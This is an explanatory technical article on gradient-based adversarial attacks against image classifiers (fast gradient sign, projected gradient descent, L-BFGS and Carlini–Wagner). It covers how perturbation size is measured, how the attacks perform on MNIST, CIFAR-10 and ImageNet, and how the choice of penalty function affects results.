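# Carlini–Wagner optimisation attacks on neural networks: smallest perturbations and the distribution of adversarial confidence

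## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients to search for the smallest change to an input that makes a neural network give an output the attacker has chosen. It balances the size of the change against a penalty on the network's scores. Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to test defences, and it broke defensive distillation, which had appeared to stop every earlier attack. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed in 2013 that a slight alteration to an image, often too slight to see, can change how a network classifies it.

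### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier is a function. Its input is a list of pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). A grey image of *h* by *w* pixels is a list of *hw* numbers, and a colour image is three times as long, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The network runs this list through layers of arithmetic and produces one score per class. These scores are the logits. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities:

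$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \cdots + e^{z_m}}$$

The softmax function converts the network's logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and that class is the network's answer.

Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph of a dog the logits 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for bird. Softmax takes their exponentials, 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each by their sum to give probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. An attacker wants the network to answer "cat". The margin is the logit of the attacker's class minus the largest logit of any other class, so it starts at 2 − 4 = −2. The adversarial probability, or adversarial confidence, is the softmax probability of the attacker's class, which starts at 11.4%. The attacker alters some pixels, and the logits move to 3 for dog, 3.5 for cat and 1 for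 bird. The margin is now +0.5 and the adversarial probability is 59.2%. The attack has succeeded because the margin is above zero.

A positive margin doesn't guarantee a high probability, because the margin compares the attacker's class only with its strongest rival, while the softmax takes in every class. Logits of 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0 give a positive margin but a probability of just 36%, and with a thousand classes the probability after a successful attack can be far lower. It can also be high. In a talk with the same title as their paper, Carlini and Wagner showed a picture that a network labelled "dog" at 83% and an altered version that it labelled "hummingbird" at 98%. If the attacker has no target class, the adversarial probability is that of the most likely wrong class.

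Terminology and sign conventions vary between papers. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, uses "confidence value" for the logit itself. Carlini and Wagner reverse the sign of the margin, so it falls as the attack makes progress.

Most of the experiments use one of three labelled image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, at 28 × 28 pixels and in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. ImageNet is a much harder task, with 1,000 classes and larger photographs, which Carlini and Wagner gave to the Inception v3 network at 299 × 299 pixels.

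### Adversarial examples and their targets

Broadly defined, an adversarial example is any input constructed so that the model's answer differs from the true one, which for images is whatever a person would say. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that this definition is hard to work with because a person must judge every candidate. Researchers mostly use a narrower definition, in which an altered version *x′* of a correctly classified image *x* is an adversarial example if the model gives it a different class and the distance between *x* and *x′* is at most some limit ε. This definition assumes that a change within ε does not alter the true class.

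An attack is targeted if the altered image has to land in a class the attacker chose beforehand, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. Carlini and Wagner regard the untargeted attack as strictly weaker, a faster and often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use a hybrid that aims the search at a chosen class but accepts any misclassification. They would count a run that aims at "cat" and ends at "bird" as a success, while Carlini and Wagner would count it as a failure, so success rates from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

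Some targets are much easier to reach than others, and a targeted result means little without the rule for choosing them. Carlini and Wagner report three cases:

- the easiest target: attack every wrong class and keep the one that needed the least change (their "best case", which is the attacker's best case);
- a random target: pick one wrong class at random ("average case");
- the hardest target: attack every wrong class and keep the one that needed the most change ("worst case").

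On Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network, the average distance in the L2 norm, explained below, was 1.36 for the easiest target, 1.76 for a random one and 2.60 for the hardest. A classifier with 80% accuracy already gets one image in five wrong, and those images need no perturbation in the easiest case, which lowers its average. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner saved time by approximating the easiest and hardest cases from 100 randomly sampled classes. The easiest class in a sample is at least as hard as the true easiest, so sampling makes the network look slightly more robust in the easiest case. For the corresponding reason, it makes the network look slightly less robust in the hardest case.

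All of this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and every weight. With this knowledge, the attacker can compute gradients. Training calculates how the network's error depends on each weight, and the same procedure can calculate how each logit depends on each pixel value, and so in which direction to change each pixel. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attacks more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and of any defence in place. The opposite is a black-box attack, in which the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs.

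Few real attackers have the model's weights. NIST assumes that they do in order to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Carlini and Wagner add a practical reason: an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack the substitute with full access, and use the results against the original model.

### Four ways to measure a change

Write δ for the perturbation, the list of differences between the altered image and the original. Four measures of its size are in common use, all of them known as norms (though L0 is not one in the strict mathematical sense):

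- L0 is the number of entries that changed at all.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest single change.

Take a grey image of four pixels and the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). Two pixels changed, so L0 is 2. L1 is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. L2 is the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5. L∞ is 0.4. Spreading the same total change evenly over all four pixels gives different answers for everything except L1:

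| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.175, −0.175, 0.175, −0.175) | 4 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.175 |

An attacker who must keep L0 small will make a few large changes, while one who must keep L∞ small will make many slight ones.

Differing conventions can make perturbation sizes hard to compare. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers often give L∞ as a fraction of 255. The common limit of 8/255 is about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. For L0, Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once however many of its three values changed, while some other attacks count each value separately. They also call L2 "root-mean-square" distance, but their formula uses the sum of the squares, not the mean. For an MNIST image, which has 784 values, this makes the L2 distance 28 times the root-mean-square.

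L2 distance also grows with the size of the image. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 16 on a 299 × 299 colour photograph, so L2 distances from different datasets are not directly comparable.

The distance must also be measured from the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack on a defence that Fort had co-developed. The code applied a limit of 8/255 in each of up to 20 rounds, but measured each round from the output of the previous one, so the perturbations added up to as much as 160/255. The attack's developers acknowledged the mistake. Computing the norm of the difference between the saved original and the final image would have revealed it.

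### What the norms leave out

None of these numbers measures what a person sees, and Carlini and Wagner did not claim that they do. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) show that two images can look alike but be far apart by these measures, and that two images can be close but look different. Slightly rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image can change at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values, with an L∞ distance of 0.87 or more out of a possible 1. In an experiment on MNIST digits, an automatic attack changed about 4.9% of the pixels, and people still read 97% of the digits correctly. When a member of the team edited digits by hand to mislead people as well as the network, changing about 4.5% of the pixels, people read 3% of them correctly.

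Recent work on L1 attacks supports the same conclusion. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the L1 limit fixed and also capped how far any single value could move. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the median largest change fell by 80%. In a few ImageNet comparisons, the capped images also scored as closer to the originals on two learned measures of visual similarity. Nobody checked this with human viewers, but it is clear enough that the L1 size of a perturbation doesn't determine how it looks.

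Perturbations at the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 can be visible, and no single L∞ value separates visible changes from invisible ones. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy (2025)*, 330 people judged photographs of birds one at a time. They did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, spotted changes of 4/255 more often than not, and were right over 80% of the time at 8/255. In a smaller study, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization (2025)*, 26 volunteers performed at chance level on photographs of faces altered by 4/255. They saw the original beside the altered copy, which should have made the task easier, so the difference between the studies probably comes from the images or the kind of noise.

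A perturbation within 8/255 can occasionally change what people see in a picture. Fort showed a lecture audience two such images with a short list of classes, and most people saw a road in the altered image of a house and a mountain in the altered image of a sea. Two hand-picked images are not enough to estimate how often this happens, but they show that some attacks counted as successful at that limit would also fool people.

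Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. If a distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. The paper also shows that a model can make mistakes because it is robust to every change within an imperfect distance. One MNIST model was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within an L∞ distance of 0.4. On digits that people had redrawn by hand within that distance, the model agreed with human readers 12% of the time, because it kept the old answer after the digit had become a different one.

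The objection matters less at smaller distances. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 misclassify ImageNet photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a step of 1/255, and no argument about perception can excuse an error at that distance. At larger distances, the norm is a convention for comparing attacks and models, and someone should also inspect the images.

### How small a change, or how bad an error

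There are two different things to ask about a classifier and an image. One is how small a change suffices to produce an error. A minimum-norm attack addresses it:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ is misclassified and } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range. The other thing to ask is how bad the error can get if the change may not exceed a budget ε. A fixed-budget attack addresses that:

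$$\text{maximise the error at } x+\delta \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

where "the error" may be the margin, or another score that rises as the model goes further wrong. Cinà and colleagues treat the two families as opposite ways of settling one trade-off, since a more confident error generally takes a larger perturbation. The Carlini–Wagner attack in its usual form is a minimum-norm attack.

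Minimum-norm and fixed-budget tests each give information that the other does not. If the smallest change that fools the model on some image is 3/255, then an attack on that image can succeed at every budget from 3/255 upwards and at none below. The cumulative distribution of these distances over many images therefore gives the robust accuracy at every budget, meaning the share of images that the model still classifies correctly when changes up to that budget are allowed. A fixed-budget test gives robust accuracy at only one budget. Scionis and colleagues make this limitation their main criticism of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models that uses a fixed set of four attacks at a single budget per norm. When they moved the L∞ budget away from the standard value, all ten ImageNet models in their comparison shifted by at least two places. But a minimum-norm result gives very little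 information about confidence, because the margin has only just passed zero at the smallest successful perturbation, and a slightly larger one might make the model overwhelmingly wrong.

An attack of any kind can give only an upper bound on the smallest adversarial distance. If it finds an adversarial example at distance 0.04, the true minimum is 0.04 or less, because the search may have missed a closer example. For the same reason, robust accuracy measured with attacks may be too high. Establishing a lower bound on the distance requires a mathematical proof.

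For very small networks, researchers can compute the true smallest perturbation and compare it with the one an attack finds. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ten images, targeting all nine wrong classes for each. They then used a verification program to search for the true minimum. Under L∞, the program finished on 38 of the 90 cases. On those, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the average proved minimum was 0.038. In many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than what the attack had found, because gradient descent had stopped at a local minimum, a point that no small step improves. Restarting from random nearby points did not help much.

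That is a good result for the attack, but the program had finished mainly where adversarial examples lay close by, since the attack's average distance over all 90 cases was 0.063. The gap in the remaining cases is unknown. The check also does not extend to networks of practical size. The verification problem is NP-complete, so in practice the time needed can increase extremely fast as the network grows, and in 2017 the limit was a few hundred units.

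For larger networks, Cinà and colleagues approximate the minimum distance by running more than a hundred attack implementations and keeping the smallest distance any of them found for each image. This gives a tighter upper bound than one attack can, but the true minimum may be smaller.

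## The fast gradient methods

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples in 2013 by running a slow optimisation for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single gradient computation so that they could generate examples fast enough to mix into a network's training data, a practice known as adversarial training. Their fast gradient sign method is a fixed-budget attack in which the attacker picks ε and takes a single step of that size in L∞.

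### A single step

The method uses the same loss that guides the network's training, usually the cross-entropy $J(x,y) = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to class *y*. This loss is close to zero when the model is confident in *y* and rises as that confidence falls. Its gradient has one entry per pixel value, positive where raising the value would raise the loss. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class:

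$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{\text{true}}))$$

A targeted attack lowers the loss for the attacker's class *t*:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, t))$$

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, or 0 if the entry is exactly zero. Every input value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full ε, however small that gradient is. Clipping then brings any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit. Carlini and Wagner describe the method as designed to be fast rather than optimal, and their own attack usually finds adversarial examples closer to the original input.

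With 1,000 classes, the untargeted form can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) therefore targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability for each image.

### The linearity argument

The formula comes from an argument about linear models. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, *w·x*, so that a perturbation δ changes it by *w·δ*. If no input can change by more than ε, the score increases most when each input changes by ε with the same sign as its weight. The score then rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average absolute weight and *n* is the number of inputs.

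This perturbation has an L∞ size of ε for any *n*, but its effect on the score grows with *n*. If ε and *m* are both 0.01, the score rises by 0.08 for an MNIST image and by about 27 for a 299 × 299 colour photograph. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero, because its contributions tend to cancel. The calculation assumes that the average weight stays the same as the input grows. If the weights shrink in proportion, the effect no longer grows.

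Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train, so a step that is optimal against a linear model should also damage a network. The reported results were striking:

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
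| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network after adversarial training | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Maxout networks are piecewise linear. An RBF network responds strongly only near certain stored points, and its low confidence when fooled fits the argument that linear behaviour produces confident errors. A softmax over ten classes always gives its top class at least 10%, so the RBF network's 1.2% comes from a different kind of output. The CIFAR-10 images had been rescaled, so the ε used on them is not a tenth of the usual pixel range.

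An ε of 0.25 is large, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the altered digits. This defence does not hold for every ε, because an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) discusses the linearity argument alongside two competing explanations. Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples lay in improbable pockets scattered among ordinary inputs, but this view lost support when later work found them in dense regions. A newer explanation attributes them to features that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can alter.

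The direct evidence on linearity is mixed. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks switch between linear pieces more often along fast gradient directions than along random ones, and concludes that the linear explanation is false. Both findings can hold, because a function can change slope often, but only slightly, and still rise steadily. The attack needs only the gradient at the original image to roughly predict how the loss changes out to distance ε, which is a weaker condition than linearity.

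### A linear example

Take an input of four values, all 0.5, and a classifier with two classes. The target's margin starts at −1.2, and its gradient is *w* = (3, 1, 1, 1) everywhere. With two classes, the adversarial probability depends only on the margin *M*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}$$

It starts at 23%. Lowering the target's loss and raising the true class's loss both mean following the sign of *w*, so the targeted and untargeted steps are the same. Each value rises by ε, and the margin becomes

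$$M = -1.2 + \varepsilon(3+1+1+1) = -1.2 + 6\varepsilon$$

A step of 0.2 reaches the boundary, where the margin is zero, and any larger step crosses it. No perturbation with a smaller L∞ size can reach the boundary, because changing each value by at most ε adds at most 6ε to the margin.

The same step is longer than necessary in L2. Its length is √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4, while the perturbation (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) also adds 1.2 to the margin and has a length of only 0.346. This shorter perturbation points in the same direction as *w*, so the value with the most influence changes most. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an L2 version of the fast gradient method that takes this direction by dividing the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking its sign.

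Steps of different sizes produce errors of very different confidence:

| Step ε | Margin | Adversarial probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 86% |

The classifier is the same in every row, so the attacker's choice of step size largely determines the confidence of the error. Similarly, when Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε on one MNIST digit, the logits of a maxout network changed almost linearly and its predictions became extreme. The 97.6% confidence they reported is therefore specific to a step of 0.25, and a step that only just fooled the network would have given lower confidence. Comparing models at the same ε, as they did on MNIST, is still informative.

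Now suppose the classifier is nonlinear, so that raising the first value increases the margin at a rate of 3 only up to a change of 0.18, then decreases it at the same rate. With a step of 0.3, the first value adds 0.54 and then subtracts 0.36, while the other three add 0.9, so the margin ends at −0.12 and the attack fails. Changing the step size does not help, because beyond 0.18 the loss from the first value exactly cancels the gain from the other three. The perturbation (0.18, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) is within the same budget but gives a margin of +0.24.

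A single step can also overshoot. If the margin starts at −1 and falls at a rate of 5 after the bend, a step of 0.18 succeeds with a margin of +0.08, but a step of 0.3 passes through the target's region and fails with a margin of −0.16.

### Repeated steps

Kurakin and colleagues handled bends by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each one:

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y_{\text{true}}))\big)$$

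Here α is the size of one step. The clip keeps every value within ε of the original image and within the valid pixel range. Without it, many small steps could add up to a change larger than ε. The clip must be measured from the original image, and the mistake Fort found was measuring it from the previous step. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1/255 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, with ε in units of 1/255, so ε = 8 gives ten steps. The targeted form subtracts the gradient step for the target's loss, as before.

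In the first bent example, six steps of 0.05 are enough, and the final margin is +0.18. The first value rises to 0.2, where its gradient has reversed, and then alternates between 0.15 and 0.2, while the other three continue to 0.3. On the original linear classifier, the same six steps end at the same point as one step of 0.3.

On ImageNet the gain depended heavily on the target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked an Inception v3 network that classified about 78% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy under attack, with ε in units of 1/255, was:

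| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated steps away from the true class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

A larger perturbation budget barely improved the single-step attack, much as in the bent example. Repeated steps without a target did hardly better in this experiment, but repeated steps towards the least likely class left almost no image correctly classified. These figures count any misclassification as a success, even if the network did not assign the image to the intended class.

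The gap is wider for networks trained on one-step examples. In the same study, such a network kept 74.5% accuracy at ε = 8 against one step towards the least likely class, but only 3.0% against repeated steps towards it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, observed this failure as it developed on CIFAR-10. Within about one pass through the training data, accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under repeated steps fell from 40.1% to zero. One step is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the budget, but the gradients at the original image and at random points within the budget went from almost parallel to almost perpendicular. Because of this gradient masking, a one-step test would have made the network seem far more robust than before.

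A one-step test can also mislead if it uses the true label. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on untargeted one-step examples classified such examples more accurately than unaltered images. They think the perturbation follows such a simple pattern that the network learns to read the label from it. Their remedy is to use the model's predicted label instead, or another attack that doesn't need the true label.

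Errors caused by repeated-step attacks are less likely to survive printing and photographing than those caused by one-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images made at ε = 16, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. This undid 12.5% of the one-step errors, 40.4% of those from repeated untargeted steps and 72.2% of those from repeated steps towards the least likely class. When they kept only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence, the rates for the two repeated attacks rose to 60.0% and 87.5%. Each test used about a hundred images, so the exact rates are rough, but high confidence in the wrong class on the digital image clearly did not guarantee that the error would survive.

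Implementations of the repeated attack also differ. Petrov and Hospedales (2019) note in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that the version in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox took *T* steps of ε/*T* and did not clip after each one. The total change to a value cannot exceed ε, but a value that reverses direction even once can no longer reach that limit. Reported results should therefore include the step size, number of steps and clipping rule, as well as the attack's name.

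### Projected gradient descent

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues recognised the repeated attack as a form of projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints. After each step, the method projects the result back into the budget by moving it to the nearest allowed point. In L∞, this is the same clipping as before. In L2, the attacker shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε, and must also keep the pixels in range.

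One variant of the iterative attack starts at a random point within the perturbation budget instead of at the original image. The attacker can restart it from other points and keep the result with the largest error. This helps when the gradient at the original image is misleading. Small steps alone may not overcome this problem.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of a random start by using half of a 16/256 perturbation budget on a random step and the other half on a single gradient step towards the least likely class. The random start raised the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0% on a standard Inception v3 network, and from 26.6% to 64.8% on a version trained on one-step adversarial examples. On the trained version, two gradient steps without a random start reached only 58.3%. That network's loss curved sharply close to the original images,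 so a gradient computed there was worse than a random direction.

More steps and more starts also help against networks trained on projected gradient descent itself. Mądry and colleagues measured the accuracy of two such networks:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
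| 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

On an ordinary MNIST network, by contrast, one step cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. A weak attack can be enough to show that an undefended network is fragile, yet still overstate the robustness of a defended one.

Mądry and colleagues also ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on a handful of images. The runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher losses. Restarts can still help, because an image counts as misclassified if any one run succeeds, and a small difference in loss can matter when the image is close to the decision boundary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained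 for robustness.

Projected gradient descent normally keeps raising the loss after the model misclassifies the input, so the model's confidence in the wrong class still depends on the budget ε. To find the smallest perturbation that works, the attacker has to repeat the attack with different budgets. Carlini and Wagner did this when they tested the earlier fast gradient methods, searching for the smallest ε that produced the target class.

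## Turning the search into an optimisation problem

Repeating a fixed-budget attack at different budgets is an indirect way to find the smallest perturbation. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already posed the problem directly as minimising the L2 norm of δ subject to the network classifying *x* + δ as a target class *t*.

Gradient descent cannot use that condition, because it needs a quantity that changes gradually and a class label changes abruptly. In the linear example with four input values, the classifier gives the same label at margins of −1.2 and −0.01, and a different one at +0.01. The label's gradient is zero on both sides of the boundary and undefined on it, so it provides no information about where the boundary lies.

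Projection does not help either, because the nearest point that the network classifies as *t* is what the attacker is trying to find. Projected gradient descent can enforce a budget because the nearest point within the budget is easy to compute. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, give this difference as the reason why finding the closest adversarial example is harder than finding the worst one within a fixed region.

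The attacker usually replaces the condition on the label with a penalty, a term added to the objective that is large while the attack is failing and shrinks as the attack gets closer to success.

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues used the network's own training loss as the penalty:

$$\text{minimise } c\,\|\delta\| + \text{loss}(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

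The loss is usually the cross-entropy for the target class. The attack is named after its optimiser, L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the objective from a short history of gradients. The attack uses a version of L-BFGS that also keeps every pixel value in the valid range.

The constant *c* sets how heavily the search penalises distance from the original image. A larger *c* keeps the image closer to the original but puts less emphasis on lowering the loss. The attacker therefore solves the problem for several values of *c* and keeps the successful adversarial example closest to the original. Szegedy and colleagues describe this as a search for the minimum *c*, but since *c* multiplies the distance here, the closest adversarial example should come from the largest *c* that still succeeds. The method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima),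 but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation.

The attack succeeded on every image tested. It made AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, label unrelated photographs as ostriches, with an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 examples. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units lost all its accuracy on the training images at an average root-mean-square change of 0.058, or about 1.6 in L2. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the same network.

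The attack was also far from optimal. In the first version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner ran their own implementation of it against randomly chosen targets:

| Dataset | L-BFGS: average L2 distance | L-BFGS: success | Carlini–Wagner: average L2 distance | Carlini–Wagner: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.24 | 100% | 1.51 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.13 | 83% | 0.31 | 100% |
| ImageNet | 0.80 | 82% | 0.37 | 100% |

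Part of this gap comes from the optimiser and from restarts at random points, which shortened the Carlini–Wagner distances by 12% on average. The choice of penalty accounts for some of the rest.

### Seven candidate penalties

Carlini and Wagner kept the general form, but moved the constant to the other term and left the penalty open:

$$\text{minimise } \mathcal{D}(x,\,x+\delta) + c\cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

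Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance, and *f* should be at or below zero exactly when the attack succeeds. A larger *c* now gives more weight to misclassification.

Carlini and Wagner proposed seven functions for *f*. The first version of the paper gives them in untargeted form, for a true class *s*, and the final version gives them in targeted form. In the table, *p* stands for softmax probabilities and *z* for logits. A raised plus sign means that negative values become zero, which produces a sharp bend called a hinge. The function softplus(*e*) = log(1 + exp *e*) is a smoothed hinge.

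| | Type | Untargeted form | Targeted form as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | Cross-entropy | $1+\log p_s$ | $1+\log p_t$ |
| $f_2$ | Softmax difference | $(p_s-\max_{i\neq s}p_i)^+$ | $(\max_{i\neq t}p_i-p_t)^+$ |
| $f_3$ | Softmax difference, smoothed | $\text{softplus}(p_s-\max_{i\neq s}p_i)-\log 2$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i\neq t}p_i-p_t)-\log 2$ |
| $f_4$ | Softmax against a threshold | $(p_s-0.5)^+$ | $(0.5-p_t)^+$ |
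| $f_5$ | Logarithm of a probability | $-\log(2-2p_s)$ | $-\log(2p_t-2)$ |
| $f_6$ | Logit difference | $(z_s-\max_{i\neq s}z_i)^+$ | $(\max_{i\neq t}z_i-z_t)^+$ |
| $f_7$ | Logit difference, smoothed | $\text{softplus}(z_s-\max_{i\neq s}z_i)-\log 2$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i\neq t}z_i-z_t)-\log 2$ |

The targeted forms of $f_1$ and $f_5$ cannot be right. At the start of an attack $p_t$ is close to zero, so $1+\log p_t$ is far below zero and would count as success before the input has changed. Minimising it would also lower the target's probability. In $f_5$, $2p_t-2$ is never positive because no probability exceeds 1, so its logarithm is undefined. Both look like mistakes in converting the untargeted formulas. The natural corrections are $-\log p_t-1$ for $f_1$ and $-\log(2p_t)$ for $f_5$, which differ only by a constant and so have the same gradient.

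The untargeted forms of these two functions also fail to meet the condition, though less badly. With natural logarithms, $f_1$ reaches zero when the true class's probability falls to 37% and $f_5$ when it falls to 50%, regardless of the other classes' probabilities. With three or more classes, the true class can still be the most likely at either point. This does little harm, because adding a constant to *f* does not change its gradient and the attacker can check the label directly. The same fault matters more in $f_4$, because its penalty disappears at 50% and the search can stall before the label changes.

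Carlini and Wagner compared the untargeted functions on 1,000 random instances. For each instance they took 20 steps of binary search over *c*, and at each value of *c* they ran 10,000 iterations of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. They repeated the comparison with three ways of keeping pixel values in range, which made almost no difference to the success rates. The cross-entropy $f_1$, the logarithm $f_5$ and both logit differences succeeded every time. The three functions built directly on softmax probabilities succeeded less often, with $f_2$ succeeding on 78% to 79% of instances, $f_3$ on 53% to 54%, and $f_4$ on 73% to 74%.

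Among the functions that always succeeded, the average L2 distance under one of the three methods was 2.03 for $f_1$, 1.11 for $f_5$, 1.11 for $f_6$ and 1.13 for $f_7$. The averages for the other three functions leave out their failures, so they are not comparable. The average for $f_1$, the cross-entropy penalty that earlier work had mostly recommended, was nearly twice those for $f_5$, $f_6$ and $f_7$.

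### Why the logit difference works

With only two classes, each function depends on the margin alone, and its slope is easy to calculate. The table gives the rate at which each untargeted penalty falls as the margin rises, per logit:

| Margin | $f_1$ | $f_4$ | $f_5$ | $f_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −14 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 | 1 |
| −7 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 1 |
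| Just below 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| +7 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0 |

If the network is confident, the search starts near the top of this table. There the softmax gives the true class nearly all the probability, and a small change to the logits barely alters it. The slope is less than one millionth, so *c* must be large enough to compensate if the penalty is to outweigh the distance term. Closer to the boundary the slope is several hundred thousand times larger, and the same *c* makes the penalty overwhelm the distance. On real networks, Carlini and Wagner found that the average gradient of a softmax-based penalty was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so no single *c* worked for the whole search.

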